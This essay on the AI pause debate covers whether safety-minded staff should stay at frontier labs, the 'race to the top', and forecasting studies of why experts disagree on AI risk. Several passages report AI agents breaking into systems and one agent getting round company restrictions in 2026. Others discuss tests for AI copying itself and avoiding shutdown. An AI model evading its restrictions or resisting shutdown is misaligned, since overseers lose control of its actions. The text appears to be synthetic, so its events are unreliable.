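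Habryka also thinks a government should be willing to risk war if a foreign laboratory is working towards superintelligence. Alexander replied that this matters only in the small fraction of possible futures where the American government cares a great deal about alignment and China's does not. In the others, he argued, the American government either would not stop or would have China as a partner.

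Buterin's objection is partly moral. He admired Alexander's essays from the 2010s, which argued that people should fight for their views with methods that favour those who are right, such as evidence and debate, and should behave as they would want everyone to behave. He thinks Plan C fails this test, because anyone can reason that AI is dangerous, that they are the good people, and that they should therefore build it first. In his view, Plan C is in practice the same as cruder calls for America to race ahead, although Alexander's tone is more careful. Buterin says he holds all of these views with medium confidence.

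The two-company example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each company has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe but believes that its own figure is 10% and its rival's is 40%. Each calculates that stopping alone would raise the risk from 25% to 40%, when the risk would actually stay at 25%. Both therefore keep racing and believe they are acting responsibly. Sharma and Monalisa describe a similar situation in their newspaper column *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, where each company can regard itself as responsible even though the race as a whole is not.

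Alexander could answer that one company may really be safer, whatever its rivals believe about themselves. To judge this, outsiders need evidence that does not come from the company. The little they have does not suggest a difference as large as 10% versus 40%, since Anthropic found in 2025 tests that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well aligned as its own. A company can still be more careful in other ways, such as holding back a model.

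### The moral argument against taking part

Many people who oppose working at AI companies do not base their view on a calculation. Mowshowitz starts from the view that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He is not a deontologist (someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results). He accepts that a person might do something slightly evil when enough depends on it, but he wants that person to admit what they are doing.

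He rejects outright the defence that somebody else would build it anyway. The defence may be right about the consequences, since an engineer's resignation barely delays the next model if the company can replace them within a month. But people do not usually excuse someone for taking part in a serious wrong just because a substitute was available.

Replaceability also weakens the case for staying. If a less careful person would take a researcher's job, staying contributes only the difference between the two. Suppose an alignment researcher's work reduces the risk by one unit a year, and a likely replacement's would reduce it by 0.8. By staying, the researcher contributes 0.2 units a year. A public warning on leaving could do more good than that even if it had only a small effect. The calculation favours staying if the researcher has rare skills or access to senior managers, or if the company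 would leave the job unfilled.

Alexander argues that using frontier models also supports the companies that build them, so critics who use the models share some of the blame. Mowshowitz thinks one customer's subscription hardly compares with a career spent developing the technology. The career certainly contributes far more to AI development, but that does not show how much involvement is acceptable.

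Holly Elmore of PauseAI US applies the moral argument to alignment researchers too. She told Shapira that nobody gets "to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic", and she criticises people by name. If she is right, the quality of their safety research does not matter, because the company uses it to make racing look responsible. An alignment researcher can reply that the models will exist anyway and somebody has to find out what is wrong with them. This reply again depends on consequences, and it is harder for people who build the models to make than for people who test them.

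### The race to the top

Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", his theory that a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic invested in it early, this attracted researchers, and other companies then set up their own teams. Once a practice has spread, the leader loses its advantage and has to introduce another good practice.

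Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, put the case for staying in front more bluntly in a September 2026 piece titled "You can't do safety from second place", which Shapira lists in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Taken literally, the title is too strong, because METR does safety work without building any frontier models, and much of the alignment research that Anthropic published in 2026 used small open models. It also conflicts with Plan C, in which the purpose of a lead is to use it up. If a company cannot do safety from second place, it can never justify a pause long enough to lose first place.

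Amodei admits that a company at the front also speeds up the field, since rivals have to respond to each of its advances. In the two-company example, suppose the careful company's good practices reduce the careless one's risk from 40% to 30%. If both keep racing, the overall risk falls from 25% to 20%. But if their competition also leaves less time for safety work, adding five points to each company's risk, the overall risk returns to 25%. The race to the top is worthwhile only if rivals copy enough of the careful company's practices to offset the added risk from acceleration.

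Several practices have now had time to spread, or to fail to.

| Practice | Who moved first | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a scaling policy | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months |
| Ending agreements that stop former staff from criticising the company | OpenAI, May 2024, after press reports | Anthropic began removing such terms on 1 June |
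| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI pledged the same within days and later announced an arrangement |
| Slowing down if every rival does | Anthropic, June 2026 | Meta's chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown in September |

The evaluators are Amodei's best recent example. But in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's announcement as allowing "at least some form" of them, which suggests that a rival can adopt a practice in name faster than in substance.

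Anthropic improved its staff agreements in response to a scandal at OpenAI, without any company leading by example. Journalists had revealed that OpenAI could take away departing employees' shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. In a statement preserved in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic said that its own employees had never risked losing vested shares this way. But it had routinely put similar non-criticism terms in severance agreements and some foreign contracts, and had come to see this as conflicting with its mission.

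Rivals have copied documents and inspections more readily than delays. The companies that refuse to copy a leader's practices are also likely to be the careless ones, whose behaviour matters most to the theory. A leader can also weaken its own practices. Once Anthropic made its pledge to pause depend on its lead over rivals, other companies had less reason to keep stricter promises.

### What people achieve by staying

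The July 2026 letter on pacing the frontier is the clearest achievement of people who stayed in their jobs. Mowshowitz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is close to Alexander's view. Mowshowitz took the number of signatures as evidence that many employees were terrified of what automated AI research might bring. Outsiders could not have produced that evidence. But Trump has since refused to slow AI down, so the letter has had a clearer effect on public discussion than on government policy.

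Staff can also influence a company because it needs them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that objections from staff and criticism from outside have achieved a lot with modest effort. He says many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff will come to see them as villains and leave, and that recruiting will become harder. Companies can also respond in weeks, while legislation might take years.

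The threat of resignation gives safety-minded employees influence only if some stay and others are willing to leave. If a rule required them all to stay, managers could ignore their objections, and if it required them all to quit, the threat would be used up at once and nobody would be left to object.

Wiblin's account of Anthropic's draft federal bill shows the limits of influence from inside the industry. Under the draft, the government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give the government's opinion no special weight. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again.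 Wiblin could not tell whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough to obtain an order.

Anthropic employs many people who worry about such risks, but it still circulated this draft. Most of them may have known nothing about it. By 30 November Amodei was publicly calling for an agency that could block dangerous models. The criticism may have contributed to that, but outsiders cannot tell how much, or whether the company's lobbyists will now ask for the same thing.

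Mikhail Samin, a persistent critic of Anthropic, makes a broader accusation in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. He says the company lobbied against mandatory scaling policies and mostly did not support SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Samin, Anthropic uses talk of safety to attract talented people who would otherwise avoid an AI company, as OpenAI once did with its nonprofit structure. He urges Anthropic's employees to stop deferring to Amodei on politics. His accusation is partly contestable because Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But if he is right about recruitment, safety-minded people intensify the AI race by joining, even when their own work is useful.

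Money makes it harder for employees to judge these arguments fairly. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from a conservative site hostile to Amodei, puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. Employees with shares may have honest reasons to stay, but they also have a financial incentive to find those reasons convincing.

### What people achieve by leaving

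Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly and accused the industry of "gambling with our ...". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which made it harder to dismiss him as self-interested. Sharma and Monalisa think the episode was more than one researcher's alarm because current Anthropic researchers publicly repeated parts of his warning. Some of the effect of his resignation therefore came from people who had stayed.

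Amodei published his first essay on pacing a few days later. In October Mowshowitz credited Coxon, together with the Hugging Face attack and the events around it, with alarming employees, getting the companies to speak up, and alerting the public and Washington. But the attack had become public in July, and detailed reports on it came out two weeks before Coxon resigned, so nobody can say how much would have happened without him. His resignation is good evidence that one person can draw attention to the danger when many people are already worried, but much weaker evidence that a resignation would do the same in a year without such events.

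Alexander's objection also applies less to Coxon than to most. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so Anthropic lost no alignment research when he left. His departure weakened Plan C only by removing whatever he would have added to the company's lead. An alignment researcher who resigned would weaken Plan C more and might get no more attention. People who accept much of Alexander's argument could therefore still want capabilities researchers to leave, unless they value the lead very highly.

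People who leave a company can also start a competing one, as Amodei and his colleagues did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Anthropic then introduced the first scaling policy and many of the practices that the race to the top relies on, but it also became one more competitor at the frontier. Its defenders can point to the practices and its critics to the added competition.

Public pressure can also lead companies to look safe instead of being safe, as Shah worried in 2023. Voters and journalists can see a published policy or a cancelled launch much more easily than they can tell whether a company's model weights are secure or its tests are any good. A company with limited staff might then move people from work that reduces risk to work that reassures the public. Shah works at Google DeepMind, so he sees this from the inside but also has an interest in less pressure.

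Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research fits his worry, because the version METR saw was less reassuring. But outside pressure also helped METR and others get better access. Pressure seems to do more good when independent experts can check the result. Wiblin's proposal partly reflects this, since he wants investigative journalists and highly informed critics to apply much of the pressure. But he also wants critics to be able to call on "fierce public and expert outrage" when there is no time for legislation, and outrage is the kind of pressure most likely to reward companies for looking safe.

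### Evidence that should make people reconsider

Alexander and others who defend Plan C would have a stronger case if the companies they consider careful wrote down how they would pause together, including what would trigger the pause, who would decide that the trigger had been met, and how much of their lead they would give up. If the companies refuse, or cannot agree on a trigger even in private, the second step of the plan looks unrealistic. The case for the plan would weaken more if outside tests kept finding little difference between careful and careless companies, because the plan only makes sense if it matters who wins.

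A company could test Irving's proposal with a modest sacrifice. It could stop its frontier training for two months, let evaluators confirm the stop, and publicly ask its rivals to do the same. If even one leading rival stopped, those who call unilateral pauses useless would have to change their minds. If none did, advocates should expect less from a second attempt. But they could infer little about Google from a refusal by Meta, since Google's chief AI executive has said he would favour a pause if everyone joined.

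People deciding whether to stay would benefit from choosing their reasons for leaving in advance. Somebody who joins Anthropic to make it safer could list what would show that this had failed, such as the company ignoring its evaluators or lobbying against a rule it publicly supports, and give the list to a friend outside the industry. If those things happened and the person found new reasons to stay, the friend could point it out. People who favour resignation could similarly track what happens to those who leave. If most get a week of attention and no policy changes, and their former teams do worse work without them, Alexander's fear that SURA damages the fallback for little gain would look justified.

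None of this would persuade Elmore, who objects to taking part however much good an insider does. It might persuade Mowshowitz in particular cases, because he accepts that a strong enough reason can outweigh the wrong. He disagrees with Alexander mostly about how often people have such a reason.

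## How far evidence has changed minds

Pause advocates and incrementalists disagree mostly about what different policies would lead to, so new evidence ought to bring them closer together. David Manheim hoped it would. In remarks that Astral Codex Ten quoted in October 2023, he predicted that evidence about alignment would keep coming in, pointing one way or the other, and that open-minded people would eventually agree on what to do.

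### Eight weeks of structured argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of this adversarial collaboration.

The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. The other eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters.

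The participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. An AI takeover that most people survived would not count.

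| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
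| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change at the top of the table owed little to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which came out just before the project began. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

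Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, both groups described the other's case much as its supporters did. But a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and the researchers accept that a deeper understanding might take longer.

The same thing had happened on a larger scale the year before. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and superforecasters spent four months in discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views. Scholars in other fields seem to change their minds somewhat more often. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed academics who had worked with their opponents. About 34%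 said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% called it complicated. But those academics could often look at new experiments, while the forecasters had mostly arguments.

### Why no single question closed the gap

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 events that might change people's minds by 2030. For the best 33, the participants estimated how likely each event was and how high the risk would be if it happened.

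The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if it did not, while Blake would barely move in either case. Their combined forecast put the chance of this finding at 22%. The expected gap between them after 2030 is about 21.6 points (0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2), down from 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate 21.5.

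Answering the best question would close about 5% of the gap, mainly because Yael would be reassured if METR found no such abilities. The sceptics would worry much more if it did find them, but they thought this very unlikely.

The larger sources of disagreement were slower to resolve. The groups differed over how soon AI would far exceed people, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to danger. These differences came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived.

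Better information about capabilities might not have changed minds much, because someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still see no reason to change their view of how dangerous it is. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Yet the median sceptic in the 2023 project had said that the risk would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not.

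### What carries over to the dispute about a pause

Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% is outside the dispute between pause advocates and incrementalists. Both camps resemble the concerned group, whose final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

The median participant in that group also gave a 5% chance to an enforced international agreement by 2030 that would stop AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 9% with such an agreement and about 22% without one. The median participant gave an 80% chance to an American law requiring tests before companies deploy AI systems, and the median risk estimate was 21% with or without the law.

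A pause advocate could cite these figures as evidence that a halt would help and mandatory testing would not, although participants spent only about ten minutes on each question, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the answers do not isolate a policy's effect. Governments that had agreed to stop AI research would probably also take the danger seriously and be able to cooperate, which would lower the risk even if the pause achieved nothing. Governments might also require testing because AI had become more frightening, which could hide a benefit from the tests.

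The question of how well society would respond is the most directly relevant to the pause debate. Alexander and Karnofsky both want a coordinated pause in principle, but their doubts are largely about whether governments would deliver one.

Agreement about the odds also matters less than it seems to. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. A study that brought together eleven pause advocates and eleven incrementalists would therefore be more informative if participants estimated the risk under several policies instead of giving one overall figure.

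### People who changed their position

Some prominent people and organisations have moved since 2020, and most of them explained why.

| Who | Earlier position | Later position | What they pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Technical research on alignment | From January 2024, policy work aimed at an international halt | Alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and governments had become more receptive |
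| David Manheim | A full moratorium looked feasible by analogy with nuclear arms control | After the September 2023 debate, thought it harder than he had argued | Another debater's arguments about the history of nuclear weapons |
| Paul Christiano | In 2023, supported scaling policies and saw a global pause as safer but difficult and costly | In November 2026, called for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress | A one-in-three chance, by his estimate, of AI able to overthrow the government within a year |
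| Dario Amodei | In 2023, company scaling policies without a general slowdown | In November 2026, a compulsory waiting period and power to block models | AI speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman | In 2023, doubted that anyone could safely prevent superintelligence | In November 2026, proposed limits on how far it could surpass people | People might lose control even of an aligned system |

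Most of these changes followed events. Manheim is the exception. Other debaters persuaded him, and his views shifted in more than one direction. Matthew Barnett largely convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, longer than he had expected. Manheim still did not accept that a policy everyone considered irrelevant would stay in force indefinitely.

Nobody in the table changed their mind about whether a coordinated stop is desirable. Amodei's policies have changed considerably, but his main beliefs have stayed the same. He still thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense.

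In February 2026 Anthropic also moved the other way, when it withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Both changes are consistent with the belief that rules should bind every company and that a company that stops alone helps its less careful rivals. A critic could instead point out that both changes suited Anthropic, which gave up a costly promise in February and by September was calling on its rivals to slow down too.

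Well-known people who have moved away from supporting a pause are harder to find. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is by a writer who had supported a pause but became warier of one in 2026. Alexander argued against unilateral stops that autumn but still wanted a coordinated one. The record may miss other cases, because campaigners who lose faith can stop campaigning without writing about it.

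### How people read the summer of 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the kind of evidence that Manheim had hoped for, but people drew different conclusions from it.

Shapira lists a 27 July piece about the attack by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, the former AI Security Institute employee, titled "We have been warned". To a pause advocate, the summer's events show that companies are not in control. OpenAI learned late of the break-in by its agents, and in September another agent got round its restrictions even after the company had paused some training. An incrementalist can point out that the attack was not a catastrophe, that outside researchers investigated it, and that it led companies to pause work and support outside evaluators. On this view, warnings are arriving while people can still act on them. Amodei took the attack as a reason to slow down but not to stop.

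Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes another division, over whether the break-ins show that the technology is uncontrollable or result from ordinary negligence across the industry. He considers the difference irrelevant to his point that safety problems have become real. The difference matters more for policy, because better security and legal liability might fix negligence but would do little about AI that nobody can control. Even so, a pause advocate can argue that negligent companies should not be building superintelligence either.

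The concerned participants in the 2023 study had already disagreed in this way about a hypothetical finding by METR that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Some would worry more, because dangerous AI would be closer. Others would worry less, because the tests would have worked and governments would probably react. One participant could not tell which effect would be larger.

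People can reason correctly from the same events and end up disagreeing more. Suppose Ana and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that safety work can keep up with capabilities. Ana thinks an attack like July's was twice as likely if safety work cannot keep up, so her estimate falls to 33%. Ben thinks some attack was almost certain either way, but that a serious response was twice as likely if safety work can keep up, so the response raises his estimate to 67%.

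They could avoid some of this by writing down beforehand how likely they think various events are under each hypothesis. For the next break-in, they might record how long they expect the developer to take to notice, and whether they expect the same weakness to reappear after a fix. Then Ben could not decide afterwards that he had expected a slow response all along.

### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

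Some of the beliefs that divide the camps can be tested soon. Researchers can check whether alignment methods carry over to stronger models, and governments can test whether inspectors would detect a hidden training run. The 2023 study suggests that any single result will shift opinions only slightly. But its participants did not forecast how several surprising results together would change their views, and pause advocates and incrementalists disagree less to begin with than the study's two groups did.

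Other questions, such as whether superintelligence built with present methods would be disastrous, can't be settled by observation without building it. Even a good outcome would leave room for argument about how large the risk had been. Someone who began evenly split between a 50% risk and a 1% risk should still give the 50% theory a 34% chance if humanity survives, because survival had even odds under that theory.

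A catastrophe would settle the dispute too late, and no one can compare a world that builds AI with one that never does. Alexander wrote in 2023 that without AI he saw a better than 50% chance that civilisation would end or be in steep decline within a century, and that engineered diseases would be the most likely cause if it ended. Someone who expects a stable world without AI will judge a very long pause differently.

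Elmore and Shah also place the burden of proof differently, so they could agree on all the facts about GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about releasing it. Astra's testers could not tell whether the model was safe. By Elmore's standard, developers have to show that their models are safe, so that uncertainty is a reason to stop. Under Shah's conditional pause, a developer stops when a model crosses a danger threshold, so an inconclusive test might let the developer continue.

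Comparing the two possible mistakes can make this dispute more precise. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as needlessly holding back a safe one, then holding a model back is the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + L). If L is 99, the threshold is 1%.

People who agree on the test results can still choose very different values of L. Alexander says that drug regulators usually keep bad medicines off the market, but that their delays cause hundreds of thousands of deaths. He thinks someone who fears that AI will destroy the world should perhaps accept a regulator that slow.

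L is partly a matter of values, since it depends on how much future generations count. But *Why They Disagree* (2025) concludes, from a computer analysis of what leading AI optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast, that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions. Manheim reached a similar conclusion about the 2023 debate.

Both conclusions have limits. The 2023 debaters were mostly people who already cared about the long-term future, so they had fewer values to disagree about. People in a public argument may also prefer to dispute facts, because it is hard to persuade an opponent to care about different things. Elmore's objection to companies deciding everyone's future without their consent does not depend on any forecast.

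### Money, work and loyalty

Anthropic's employees can lose a lot if investors decide that frontier development should stop. Its leaders can also profit from sounding worried, since a company that warns about its own products looks responsible and powerful. Alberto notes that some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing before the share sale. He thinks Amodei is mostly honest, because Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about, and because someone who needs to satisfy investors can still care about other things.

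Pause advocates have less money at stake, but they have interests too. Campaign groups need donors and volunteers, who may leave if the danger seems to lessen. A person who has spent years warning of catastrophe would find it painful to conclude that the warnings were wrong, and might lose friends by saying so.

Loyalty may influence views as much as money does. In the 2023 study, the most informative short-term question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would change their estimates if superforecasters did. The concerned group would cut its estimate to 6% if three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, but the same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The five included Christiano, Shah and MIRI's Nate Soares. One sceptic complained that the other side lived in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

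Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information than to follow it out of tribal loyalty. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to move first, the group can be slow to respond to evidence that each member would have found convincing alone.

Statements deserve more trust when the speaker gives something up to make them, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. A campaigner who publicly said that a pause had become less urgent would deserve similar credit. Such sacrifices are evidence that people believe what they say, but do not show that they are right.
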